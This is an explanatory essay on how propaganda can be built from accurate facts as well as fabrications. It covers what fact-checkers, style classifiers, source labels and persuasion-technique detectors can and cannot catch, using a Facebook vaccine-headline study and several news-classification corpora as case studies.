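# Propaganda from True Facts and Fabricated News: What Automated Detection Catches and Misses

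## How true statements can mislead, and what detectors look for

Propaganda is communication designed to move an audience towards an opinion or action the communicator has already chosen. The word comes from the Sacra Congregatio de Propaganda Fide, which the Vatican founded in 1622 to spread the Catholic faith, and it lost its neutral sense because that mission also meant opposing Protestantism. In *Propaganda & Persuasion*, Jowett and O’Donnell (2015) define propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" in a way that serves the propagandist. Neither definition requires the message to be false. A ministry can run a propaganda campaign while publishing only accurate figures, and the British Library, which held an exhibition on propaganda in 2013, counted efforts to teach children to cross the road safely as propaganda.

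Fabricated news consists of invented reports presented as news. These reports are false by definition, but their purposes vary. Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* that satirists and clickbait writers often make up stories without wanting to change anyone's opinion.

The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* adds three terms, which it sorts by falseness and harm. Misinformation is false information shared without meaning harm. Disinformation is false information knowingly shared to cause harm. Malinformation, a word that has drawn objections, is genuine information shared to cause harm, often by making private material public. The report avoids the term "fake news" as inadequate and increasingly politicised. Da San Martino, Shaar and colleagues (2020) object to it for another reason. In *Prta*, which describes a program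 that highlights persuasive devices in news articles, they argue that the term leads people, including fact-checkers, to attend only to whether a story is true. They call propaganda and disinformation "orthogonal", since propaganda can be true or false and harmful or harmless.

Truth and manipulative purpose therefore vary independently, and every combination occurs:

| | No aim of steering the audience | Aim of steering the audience |
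|---|---|---|
| **Statements true** | A newspaper prints the Olympic medal table | A broadcaster covers the Games accurately but dwells on its own country's athletes to stir patriotism |
| **Statements false** | A reader passes on a rumour that she believes | The Russian secret police forge *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, the "minutes" of a Jewish plot that never existed |

Anyone with the right records can check whether a statement is true, which determines its row in the table. Its column depends on the intent behind it, which usually can't be determined from the text alone.

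The Olympic example comes from Jowett and O'Donnell, who class American television coverage of several Games as white propaganda. White propaganda names its source correctly and tends to be accurate. Black propaganda hides its source or credits a false one, and spreads lies. Gray propaganda falls between the two; its source may be misidentified, and its accuracy is uncertain. Because this scheme ties honesty about the source to accuracy of the content, accurate reports from a concealed source don't fit neatly into it.

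In Jowett and O'Donnell's summary, Jacques Ellul, who wrote a 1965 book on propaganda, held that truth cannot distinguish propaganda from other communication, because propaganda "uses truth, half-truth, and limited truth". He also thought nearly all biased messages were propaganda, even when the bias was unconscious. Jowett and O'Donnell find this too broad to use and insist that propaganda requires deliberate intent. A program that processes text has no direct access to intent, so it may measure something closer to Ellul's notion even if its designers prefer the narrower one. Da San Martino and colleagues acknowledge something similar in their survey. They note that persuasive techniques show in the wording, whereas identifying the intent behind a campaign takes evidence from outside the text, such as signs that the accounts spreading it act together.

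### Ways of misleading without a false sentence

Selection, also known as cherry-picking or card stacking, is the choice of which true facts to report and which to leave out. It is hard to call this an error in itself, because every report leaves some facts out. Selection misleads when the audience assumes the chosen facts are representative of those left out.

Loaded language uses emotional words to add a judgement to a fact. One example in *Prta* is a headline that opens with a judgement, "Outrage", before reporting that Donald Trump suggested injecting disinfectant. Officials can also choose words that make a fact less emotional. Jowett and O’Donnell's examples include a US government report that used "food insecurity" where others would write "hunger", and the phrase "collateral damage" for civilians killed or injured. A fact-checker would struggle to mark any of these examples false.

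When a newspaper runs the same kind of story every week, regular readers may well form a belief about how common such events are. But the repetition adds no statement about their frequency that anyone could check.

A half-truth is an accurate claim that leaves out a fact which would change what the audience concludes. Someone may omit the fact through ignorance or haste. Using accurate statements to mislead on purpose is called paltering, which *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* defines as causing a false belief through a truthful statement. Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, give the example of an executive who has found only one suitable candidate for a job and tells that candidate that many impressive people want it. This is true, but the candidate doesn't know that none of the others fits the post, and so bargains less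 hard. They say that paltering can persuade better than lying, is harder to discover, and lets a palterer who is caught deny having lied.

Accurate statements can mislead even when nobody intends it, and Powell and colleagues have experimental evidence of this. The American Diabetes Association's website listed ten "myths" about diabetes, among them that people with diabetes can't eat sweets or chocolates. In an earlier study, the researchers found that people who read the list did worse on a test of basic diabetes knowledge than people who had not seen it. Rewording the myths as questions removed the harm. The explanations printed under the myths did similar harm until the researchers rewrote them, changing the content as little as they could. The list is a slightly imperfect example of misleading by truth, because the site applied the label "myth" to statements that were partly or even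 largely true, and that label comes close to a false claim. The rewritten explanations are better evidence, because the rewriting mostly changed order, emphasis and clarity.

### Information Manipulation Theory

The philosopher Paul Grice helped to explain why listeners draw false conclusions from true sentences. He observed that people in conversation assume that the speaker is cooperating. They expect the speaker to give enough information (the maxim of quantity), to say only what is true and well founded (quality), to keep to the point (relation, or relevance) and to be clear (manner). They use these expectations to fill in what the speaker left unsaid.

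In the late 1980s, deception researchers usually instructed participants either to lie or to tell the truth. Steven McCornack, a communication scholar who was then a doctoral student, instead described situations that had led other people to lie and asked participants what they would say. He expected to sort the answers into true and false but couldn't, because the typical answer mixed the two. His Information Manipulation Theory, published in 1992, treats a deceptive message as a covert breach of one or more of Grice's maxims. Sarcasm also breaches the maxim of quality, but it isn't deceptive because the breach is open.

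*Linguistic indicators for predicting the veracity of online health rumors* pairs each maxim with a form of deception. The table below adds answers that a seller might give to "Does this car need any maintenance?" when the car is due for a major service next month and has worn wipers.

| Maxim | Form of deception | The seller's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Falsification | "No, none at all." |
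| Quantity | Omission | "It could do with new wiper blades." |
| Relevance | Evasion | "It's a great car, it's always run beautifully." |
| Manner | Equivocation | "Nothing out of the ordinary." |

Only the first answer has to be false. The evasive answer comes from Powell and colleagues, who note that it also breaks the maxim of quantity because it, too, leaves out the coming service.

The theory has had a mixed reception. In early experiments, McCornack and Timothy Levine found that people judged all four kinds of breach deceptive, falsification most of all. In a Hong Kong replication, participants judged only falsification and irrelevance deceptive, so the judgement seems to depend partly on culture. Scott Jacobs and colleagues objected in 1996 that the theory lists breaches without explaining how they create false implications. The objection is fair, and it matters for detection. The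 remark about wiper blades misleads only because the buyer assumes the seller would have mentioned anything bigger. McCornack later called the 1992 version a framework for describing deception and hardly a theory, and in 2014 he and his colleagues published a second version about how people produce deceptive speech.

According to the 2014 version, omission is the most common form of deception, and a listener can rarely detect it without already knowing the missing fact. The theory's first formal test, *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), covered other parts of it. Morrison et al. predicted, and found in data from two institutions, that falsification occurs more often than vagueness, and vagueness more often than irrelevance. Their stated ranking doesn't include omission, so the claim that omission is the most common form still needs testing.

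Even when people lie, much of what they say is true. For *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked participants to write a truthful account of an event from their lives and a second version with lies embedded in it, then highlight the lies. The typical deceptive version was about two-thirds truthful. A language model trained on the 2,088 statements distinguished truthful from deceptive ones with 64% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers attribute the difficulty to how closely the deceptive statements resemble truthful ones. A detector of this kind has even less to find in a statement that contains no lies.

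### Ten true burglary reports

In a hypothetical town, police identify a suspect in each of the year's 200 burglaries. In 10 cases the suspect is a foreign national. The local newspaper reports those 10, accurately and in plain language, and ignores the other 190. Foreign nationals are therefore the suspects in every burglary the paper covers, though they are the suspects in only 5% of all the burglaries. A reader who relies on the paper could reasonably conclude that foreigners commit most of the town's burglaries. If foreign nationals are 8% of the residents, they are under-represented among the suspects.

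Four kinds of automated detector might process these articles.

Claim verification, or automated fact-checking, takes a stated claim, retrieves evidence about it and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes it. The program extracts from one article the claim that police arrested a foreign national over a break-in on Mill Street on 3 March, finds the police log and returns "supported". It correctly returns the same answer for the other nine articles. If the newspaper had printed "foreigners commit most burglaries here", the program could have checked that sentence against the police figures and returned "refuted". But the newspaper never prints this false claim, which readers infer from the articles.

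A style classifier sorts texts by wording and form, without checking facts. It might use word sequences, sentence length, readability scores or certain keywords. It would most likely label ten sober crime reports "ordinary news" because they resemble ordinary local news. If the editor rewrites one to open with "Another foreign thug preys on our pensioners", the classifier may score it as more suspicious, although the burglary, the suspect and the elderly victim are unchanged. A report of an entirely invented burglary, written in sober prose, would probably pass.

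A source label is a rating that a person or organisation gives to an outlet, and every article from that outlet inherits it. Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for accuracy, bias and propaganda, has supplied such labels to researchers. Our newspaper's label depends on what the rater looked at. A rater who checked the facts would call it reliable, while one who compared its crime pages with the police figures might call it propagandistic, and that label would then apply to its football results too. Researchers often use source labels to train style classifiers, but a classifier trained this way can learn to recognise publishers instead of propaganda. Da San Martino and colleagues describe a 2017 classifier that seems to have done this, since it performed well only on articles from outlets in its training data.

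Technique detection marks passages that use a listed persuasive device, whether or not the passage is true. The list behind *Prta* has 18 devices, including loaded language, name calling, appeal to fear and repetition, but not card stacking. A program of this kind should mark nothing in the plain reports. In the rewritten one, it should mark "thug" and "preys on" but not the selection of stories. Repetition is on the list, but the program looks for it within a single article, while the newspaper's repetition is spread over a year of issues. Da San Martino and colleagues hoped to add cherry-picking and omission later, and wrote that this would require analysis beyond the text of one article.

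Better training would not remove that limit. Suppose a second newspaper reports all 200 burglaries, and its ten articles about foreign suspects match the first newspaper's word for word. A detector that judges one article at a time has to give the same result for both papers' versions, however capable it is, because the input is identical. A strong language model could look up the police figures and add a note that foreign suspects account for 5% of burglaries. The note would help readers of either paper, but it would not show which paper had selected its stories. Of the four detectors, only the source label can show that, and only if the rater noticed the selection.

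Comparing the newspaper's selection with the full list of burglaries, however, makes the pattern obvious. If the newspaper had picked 10 of the 200 cases at random, its selection would have included 0.5 cases with a foreign suspect on average. The chance of randomly picking exactly the 10 that it did is one in C(200, 10), or about one in 22 quadrillion. So the choice was not random, but the calculation doesn't show who made it or why. Perhaps the police press office announced only those ten arrests and the newspaper printed whatever it received. The calculation also requires a complete list of events. Such a list exists for burglaries that victims report, but nobody keeps one for most events in the news.

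### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers mostly score detectors with three numbers. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct. Recall is the share of target items that the detector finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything (full recall, poor precision) or by flagging one certain case (full precision, hardly any recall). Accuracy, the share of all items sorted correctly, is less reliable when targets are rare. In QProp, a dataset that Da San Martino and colleagues review, 5,737 of 51,294 articles are labeled propaganda. A program that flagged nothing would be 89% accurate on it, with a recall of zero.

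Precision, recall and F1 all depend on which articles the labels count as targets. Suppose a set of 100 articles contains 10 fabricated stories, the 10 burglary reports and 80 ordinary articles, and a detector flags 9 of the fabricated stories and 3 of the ordinary articles. If the label is "contains a false claim", precision is 9/12, or 0.75, recall is 9/10, or 0.90, and F1 is 0.82. If the label is "misleads its readers", the burglary reports also become targets. With the same detector output, precision stays at 0.75, but recall drops to 9/20, or 0.45, and F1 drops to 0.56.

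Scores also depend on the unit being scored. The 2019 model behind *Prta* reached an F1 of 60.71, on a scale of 0 to 100, when it only had to decide whether a sentence contained any of the 18 techniques. Its F1 was 22.58 when it also had to find the exact words and name the technique.

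## Accurate vaccine stories on Facebook and their measured effect

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (*Science*, May 2024) estimates the effect of accurate stories about COVID-19 vaccines on readers. In it, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied links that Americans saw on Facebook from January to March 2021, the first months of the US vaccine rollout.

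Fact-checkers had flagged some of the links as misinformation. Others, which the researchers call "vaccine-skeptical", carried no flag but still suggested that the vaccines were harmful. Many of these were accurate reports from mainstream newspapers. The researchers estimated that, in total, the vaccine-skeptical links lowered Americans' intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as the flagged ones.

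### The death of a Miami doctor

The most-viewed link led to a *South Florida Sun Sentinel* story republished by the *Chicago Tribune*. Its headline began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and added that the CDC, the US public health agency, was investigating why. According to Michigan Public (2021), the article was factual and noted in January that no link had been found between the shot and the death. In April the *Tribune* updated it to say that the medical examiner didn't have enough evidence to conclude whether the vaccine had played a role.

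Every statement in the headline was true, but a reader who saw nothing else could easily conclude that the vaccine killed the doctor. The headline is a half-truth because it omits the article's point that no link between the vaccine and the death had been established. It also doesn't indicate how many deaths to expect by chance. When a country vaccinates tens of millions of people, some will die within two weeks of a dose regardless of the vaccine's effects. Most people on Facebook see only the headline. Walsh, in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, reports that more than 90% of social media users read no further.

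### From survey answers to a national estimate

Allen, Watts and Rand define the impact of a link as its persuasive influence combined with its exposure. In simplified form:

impact per user = change in intention per view × views ÷ number of users

A weak message can therefore do more harm than a strong one if more people see it. On a hypothetical platform with 100,000 users, 1,000 people see a fabricated story about microchips in the vaccine, which lowers their vaccination intentions by 2 percentage points. An accurate story about a rare death lowers intentions by only 0.5 points among people who see it, but 50,000 people do. Averaged over all users, the fabricated story lowers intentions by 0.02 points and the accurate one by 0.25 points, or 12.5 times as much.

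VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments that measured persuasion among a total of 18,725 American participants. In the first, 8,603 people saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after seeing the post, they answered questions about their willingness to get vaccinated. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered intentions by 1.5 points on average. The effect didn't vary significantly with participants' age, gender, party or earlier intentions, but it varied a great deal from item to item, so false posts were not necessarily persuasive.

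The second experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely. Separate raters judged whether each headline was surprising, plausible, familiar or favourable to one political party, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the suggested effect on health consistently predicted how much a headline changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. Whether the headline came from a mainstream site or a low-quality one made no significant difference. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but when the researchers put falsity and suggested harm into the same analysis, only suggested harm remained significant. With 90 headlines, the analysis could have missed a modest separate effect of falsity.

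After testing 130 headlines, the researchers estimated the effects of the 13,206 vaccine links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains that they combined crowd ratings with a language-processing model to predict how much each link would change the intentions of someone who saw it. Facebook supplied the view counts. The links received 2.7 billion views, of which the flagged links received 8.7 million, or 0.3%. The *Tribune* story alone received 54.9 million, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

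The totals below appear in *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre. They are averages over Facebook's roughly 233 million US users. The per-view figures are rough calculations from those totals.

| | Flagged links | Unflagged vaccine-skeptical links |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Change in intentions per view | About −1.3 points | Between about −0.2 and −1.3 points |
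| Total change per user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The flagged links had 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or 0.037 views per user. Dividing their 0.05-point effect by 0.037 gives about 1.3 points per view, close to the 1.5 points in the first experiment. For the unflagged vaccine links, only a range can be estimated. If all of them had been vaccine-skeptical, each user would have seen an average of 11.5, and each view would have had an effect of 0.2 points. Rand describes the unflagged material as less harmful per exposure than the flagged, which puts its effect below 1.3 points per view. For its total effect to be 46 times as large, it must have had at least 400 million views.

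By the same arithmetic, the *Tribune* headline would have matched the combined effect of all the flagged links if each view had lowered vaccination intentions by just over 0.2 points.

The 46-fold figure compares the total effects of accurate and false stories. The accurate stories had a larger total effect because far more people saw them, although the false ones had a stronger effect per view. AAAS's *Studied on social media*, the press release from the publisher of *Science*, describes the factual content as "46 times more effective at driving vaccine hesitancy", which can easily be misread to mean that one accurate story was 46 times as persuasive as one false one.

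### How far to trust the estimate

The experiments measured intentions to get vaccinated, which ScienceAlert points out are not the same as vaccinations. The researchers estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated without the vaccine-skeptical content, a figure that Allen calls "back-of-the-envelope" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). A drop of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million people would be 5.3 million, so the researchers presumably allowed for some gap between intention and action.

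The extrapolation is a bigger leap because a survey participant reads one headline and then answers questions about it, while a Facebook user may scroll past the same headline without taking it in, or see it after a dozen others like it. If the tenth alarming story changes a person's mind less than the first, multiplying a single-view effect by the number of views overstates the total. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) also explains that the researchers counted only links that they predicted would lower intentions. The −2.28 points are therefore not the net effect of vaccine news on Facebook, which would include the opposite effect of stories that encouraged people to get vaccinated.

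These problems affect the size of both totals. The ratio between them has a separate weakness, because flagging itself reduces exposure. Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people, and in December 2020 it had announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Allen, Watts and Rand attribute the low exposure to "some combination of low baseline user viewership and explicit downranking by Facebook". They therefore compared stories that Facebook had left alone with stories whose reach it had reduced. Few people might have read the flagged stories anyway, but the 46-fold difference can't show that fact-checking was unimportant, since successful fact-checking would also produce a large ratio.

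The data cover only links, not photos, videos or text posts. The researchers therefore call their total a lower bound, but the gap could also distort the ratio if false claims circulated more in the missing formats. Prohibited claims may have survived Facebook's removals. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) evaluated those removals and found growth in several topics that the company's rules banned, including allegations of severe adverse reactions and unethical ingredients.

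### Later experiments

In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that tested persuasion separately from exposure. They had language models write news articles with a positive or negative slant. Some articles used only selected facts from mainstream reports, some exaggerated, and some contained fabrications. The fabrications strongly affected readers' feelings and opinions, but no more than the selected facts did. CSSLab's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version with 503 participants, which may be too few to detect a small advantage for lying.

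This seems to conflict with the vaccine study, in which flagged links were more persuasive per view, but that was probably because the flagged stories alleged worse things. Microchips in a vaccine are more alarming than one unexplained death. When the 2025 experiment varied slant and truth separately, falsehood gave no detectable advantage. That fits the earlier finding that the harm a story suggested mattered more than whether it was false.

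Two studies from 2026 give reasons for caution about large effects of any kind. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) summarises a field experiment in which researchers cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. They found no measurable change in beliefs about false claims, attitudes or polarisation. This supports the view that fringe outlets have little total influence, but mainstream stories like the *Tribune*'s would have stayed in the feeds, so the experiment did not measure their effect.

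*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) used two large panels, one about COVID-19, and found no significant link between social media use and a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. That measure could miss the effect of a misleading true statement. Someone who decided against vaccination because the *Tribune* headline frightened them could still correctly mark "a doctor died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccine" as true.

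### Journalism, and whether to suppress it

None of this makes the *Tribune* story propaganda. Allen, Watts and Rand measured effects, not motives, and their results are no evidence that either newspaper wanted to discourage vaccination. The CDC was investigating the death, so it was news. If opponents of vaccination shared such a story for their own purposes, the propaganda would lie in how they used it.

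Facebook was uneasy enough about the story to shelve its report for the first quarter of 2021, which listed the link as its most viewed. It released the report only after *The New York Times* revealed its existence. Redmond, in *Facebook's Most Viewed Article in Q1 Cast Doubt on COVID-19 Vaccine*, quotes company spokesman Andy Stone, who pointed out that the *Times* had covered the same death. On whether it would have been right to remove that story as misinformation, Stone wrote, "Of course not". It is hard to disagree, and the researchers don't propose removal either. They describe balancing free expression against preventing harm as a normative question with no straightforward solution.

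### Training a detector on fact-checkers' verdicts

If a detector is trained on this material, with flagged links as the targets and all other links as acceptable, the *Tribune* story becomes an example of acceptable news. Even a detector that reproduced every verdict, with precision and recall of 1.0, would catch links responsible for only 0.05 of the 2.33 points of estimated harm, or about 2%. That share would be higher if flagging hadn't already reduced those links' reach, but the *Tribune* story would still pass. Source labels would help little, because sites with low credibility ratings received only 5.1% of the views and the *Tribune* is a reputable newspaper.

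The labels also don't cleanly separate false stories from true ones. Fact-checkers had flagged some links as out of context, and even an accurate story can be presented that way. Other links may lack a flag only because nobody checked them. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Allen and Rand write that platforms often exempt politicians from fact-checking and give low priority to checking posts from mainstream sources. A detector trained on the resulting labels would learn those priorities along with the fact-checkers' judgements.

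The model that Allen, Watts and Rand built is also a kind of detector. It predicts how much a headline will lower vaccination intentions, whether or not the headline is true, so it can pick out stories like the *Tribune*'s. But it would also pick out an accurate warning about a contaminated batch, which people should act on, because a drop in intentions doesn't show that anyone has been misled. Allen and Rand later suggested defining misleading content by its measured effect on relevant beliefs, which is better because beliefs can be compared with the evidence. Researchers could ask people how often the vaccine causes death, before and after showing them the headline, and see whether their answers move away from the best estimate. They would need new experiments for each subject and a reasonably settled answer to compare with.

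Some headlines can be checked more easily, by comparing them with their articles. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies how to detect social media previews, made of an image and a headline, that lead people to an interpretation the full article doesn't support. This approach could suit the *Tribune* story, because the article contained the fact that the headline left out. Another example comes from Allen, who says in the Penn Engineering release that the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 election reported that military ballots found in the trash were mostly votes for Donald Trump, under a headline that didn't mention there were only nine ballots. If the article gave the number, a program could find the omission by comparing the headline with the text. This wouldn't work for the ten burglary reports, because none of them contains the missing facts.

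## Style classifiers that find partisan writing but not falsehood

A style classifier needs no evidence from outside the text, so it can score an article as soon as it appears. Its appeal also rests partly on an idea from forensic psychology that people describe invented events differently from remembered ones. Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, tested what a program can learn about a news article from its style. They could identify extremely one-sided articles fairly well, but not false ones.

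### Nine publishers before an election

The researchers collected articles that nine publishers had posted on Facebook over seven weekdays in September 2016, shortly before the US presidential election. Three of the publishers, ABC News, CNN and Politico, were mainstream. The other six, three on the left and three on the right, were "hyperpartisan", or extremely one-sided. Four BuzzFeed journalists had already checked the posts for accuracy. The sites changed so quickly that the researchers recovered only 1,627 articles, which became the BuzzFeed-Webis Fake News Corpus.

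| Publishers | Mostly true | Mixture of true and false | Mostly false | No factual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 806 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Left-wing | 182 | 51 | 15 | 8 |
| Right-wing | 276 | 153 | 72 | 44 |

An article could interpret an event in its author's own way and still be rated "mostly true", as long as it didn't misrepresent events, numbers or quotes, make anything up, or speculate without support. A story built from carefully selected facts and loaded words could therefore get the top rating. Usually only one journalist reviewed each article, though every "mostly false" rating got a final check.

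Potthast and colleagues call the mixed and mostly false articles "fake news". "Faulty" is a better word, since 212 of these 299 articles were mixtures of true and false. Hyperpartisan publishers produced 291 (97%) of the faulty articles. But the table also shows that 458 of these publishers' 749 articles (61%) were mostly true, leaving out items with no factual content. The share ranged from about half at Freedom Daily to about nine in ten at The Other 98%.

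The journalists rated the accuracy of each article, but the corpus labels articles as hyperpartisan based on their publisher. A plain, balanced report from Occupy Democrats would still count as hyperpartisan.

### What the classifier measured

The classifier counted sequences of one to three characters, parts of speech and stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). It also used ten readability scores, word lists for various themes, the proportions of quoted words and external links, and the number and length of paragraphs. The researchers discarded character, stop-word and part-of-speech sequences that appeared in fewer than a tenth of the articles, because rare features can make a classifier fit its training data too closely. For comparison, they trained another model on ordinary vocabulary, which mostly reflects an article's topic.

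The researchers trained the classifier on six publishers and tested it on the other three, one from each political group, then rotated the publishers until they had tested all nine. When they tested it on CNN, the training data contained no CNN articles, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising CNN's house style.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from flagging every article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
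| Find hyperpartisan articles in the whole corpus | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Find faulty articles among the hyperpartisan ones | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The classifier is useful for detecting hyperpartisan writing, but it also flagged 38% of mainstream articles as hyperpartisan. The vocabulary model performed almost as well, with an F1 of 0.74.

For the falsehood task, the researchers left out the mainstream publishers, including CNN and Politico. This made the test much more informative, because a classifier could otherwise have earned some of its score just by recognising partisan writing. They also trained separate classifiers for the left and the right, which helped a little; a single classifier had reached an F1 of only 0.41. Even so, precision was 0.43 in a set where 39% of the articles were faulty, so a flagged article was only slightly more likely to be faulty than one picked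 at random. Calling every article true would have been right 61% of the time, against 55% for the classifiers.

This doesn't prove that wholly invented stories have no recognisable style. Only 87 of the faulty hyperpartisan articles were mostly false. The other 204 were mixtures, a rating that also covered accurate articles under false headlines and reports based on unconfirmed information. The classifier had to separate these from mostly true articles by the same publishers, which is harder than spotting a hoax. On a separate set of 360 articles, Potthast and colleagues' style features did distinguish one kind of invention, satire, from real news with an F1 of 0.81, although satirists usually want their readers to notice the invention.

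### Unmasking

When the classifier sorted articles into left-wing, right-wing and mainstream, it correctly identified only 20% of the left-wing ones and labelled two-thirds of those it missed as right-wing. The researchers suspected that the two sides wrote alike. To check, they trained a classifier on only right-wing and mainstream articles, and it put 74% of left-wing articles in the right-wing class. A classifier trained on only left-wing and mainstream articles put 66% of right-wing articles in the left-wing class.

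They then adapted Unmasking, a method that Moshe Koppel and colleagues had published in 2007 for deciding whether two texts have the same author. It works in three steps:

1. Train a simple classifier to tell two bodies of text apart by how often each uses the 250 most frequent words.
2. Remove the words that helped it most, and train it again.
3. Repeat, recording how accuracy falls.

Two novels by one writer might differ mainly because one has a heroine and the other a hero. A classifier can easily tell them apart by "she" and "he", but when those words are removed, its accuracy drops fast because few differences remain. Two writers tend to differ in many small habits, so accuracy drops more slowly. A fast drop therefore suggests a shared style.

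Potthast and colleagues compared sets of 100 articles instead of single texts and averaged five runs. The curve for left against right fell distinctly faster than the curve for either against the mainstream. They cautiously conclude that left-wing and right-wing extremism have a common writing style. But the six hyperpartisan publishers were all successful on Facebook, so it could also be the style of sites that write for Facebook. In either case, the style doesn't indicate falsehood, because when the researchers compared faulty, accurate and satirical articles in the same way, the faulty and accurate ones were the most alike.

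### Using a partisan detector to find falsehood

Suppose a platform used the hyperpartisan classifier to flag false news. The corpus allows a rough estimate of the results, assuming the classifier flags accurate and faulty articles from the same group of publishers at the same rate. That assumption is reasonable because style was a poor way to distinguish the two.

The classifier would flag about 667 of the 749 hyperpartisan articles (89%) and about 309 of the 814 mainstream articles with factual content (38%). Of these 976 flagged articles, about 262 would be faulty and 714 mostly true.

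| Detector | Articles flagged | Faulty articles among them | Precision | Recall | F1 for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan classifier as measured | 976 | 262 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Perfect hyperpartisan classifier | 749 | 291 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Flag every article | 1,563 | 299 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Nearly three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. Even if the classifier detected hyperpartisan writing perfectly, its F1 for falsehood would rise only to 0.56, because it would still flag all 458 mostly true hyperpartisan articles.

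Potthast and colleagues propose a more sensible use, helping fact-checkers decide what to read. By the same arithmetic, fact-checkers could skip 38% of the articles and still find 88% of the faulty ones. That would save them a lot of work, as long as nobody treated a flag as proof that an article was faulty.

The classifier might also catch misleading articles that fact-checkers miss. Its mistakes would include about 408 mostly true hyperpartisan articles, some of which probably misled readers through selective use of facts or loaded language. But the journalists didn't rate whether an article was misleading, so the corpus can't show how many of the 408 were propaganda built from true facts and how many were honest journalism with a strong point of view.

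### How source labels hide the difference

Potthast and colleagues had an accuracy rating for each article, so they could see that partisanship and falsehood did not always coincide. Most large collections have only source labels.

In *Truth of Varying Shades* (2017), Rashkin, Choi and colleagues trained a classifier to sort articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. They labeled each training article according to how *US News & World Report* had classed the site that published it. They noted that propaganda often combines truths, falsehoods and ambiguities, so the propaganda label did not mean that an article was false.

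Their classifier used sequences of up to three words. It reached an F1 of 0.91 on new articles from outlets in its training data, but only 0.65 on articles from other outlets. Random guessing would have scored 0.26, so some of what it learned applied to other outlets, but a good deal was specific to the sites it was trained on. All of its propaganda training articles came from one outlet, and the words it associated most strongly with propaganda included "vaccines" and "syria", which accurate articles on those topics also have to use.

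The study also found that unreliable articles addressed the reader as "you" up to 6.7 times as often as trusted ones, and that some classes of unreliable article used number words less than half as often. A propagandist who published carefully selected statistics in an impersonal tone would look trustworthy on both measures. Rashkin and colleagues also tested models on individual statements that PolitiFact had rated. Their best model sorted true from false with an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.39 for always choosing the more common answer.

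Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, directly tested whether a classifier trained on source labels could judge individual articles. They trained an improved classifier on Rashkin and colleagues' data, then ran it on 1,380 articles that the BuzzFeed journalists had rated. Its most frequent label was "hoax" for both mostly false and mostly true articles. It labelled slightly more of the mostly true articles as trusted, but the difference was negligible.

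The same classifier did better on 145 articles that had spread claims investigated by Snopes, a fact-checking site. It was more likely to label the false ones as hoaxes or propaganda. Torabi Asr and Taboada think it did better because the Snopes articles covered many subjects, whereas the BuzzFeed articles were all about the election. Dubious sites favour certain subjects, so a classifier can find some false stories by recognising those subjects, but not when every article is about the same one.

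### Proppy and the outlets it had not seen

Proppy was a public website that grouped news articles by event and ranked them by how propagandistic they seemed. A short paper on the system (Barrón-Cedeño, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2019) reported an F1 of 0.97 for separating propaganda from all other articles in Rashkin and colleagues' data. A longer article, *Proppy* (Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues, 2019), examined whether classifiers achieved scores like this by recognising which outlet had published an article.

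The researchers built QProp for this, a dataset drawn from 104 outlets. Its source labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, which classed ten of the outlets as propagandistic. The researchers expected short character sequences to work better than word sequences on outlets absent from the training data, because characters capture habits such as punctuation and word endings, while words mostly capture subject matter.

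| Test | F1 on familiar outlets | F1 on unseen outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues, four classes | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Torabi Asr and Taboada's version of the same test | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Propaganda or not, Rashkin and colleagues' data, word sequences | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Propaganda or not, Rashkin and colleagues' data, character sequences | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| QProp, word sequences | 0.76 | 0.45 |
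| QProp, character sequences | 0.82 | 0.64 |

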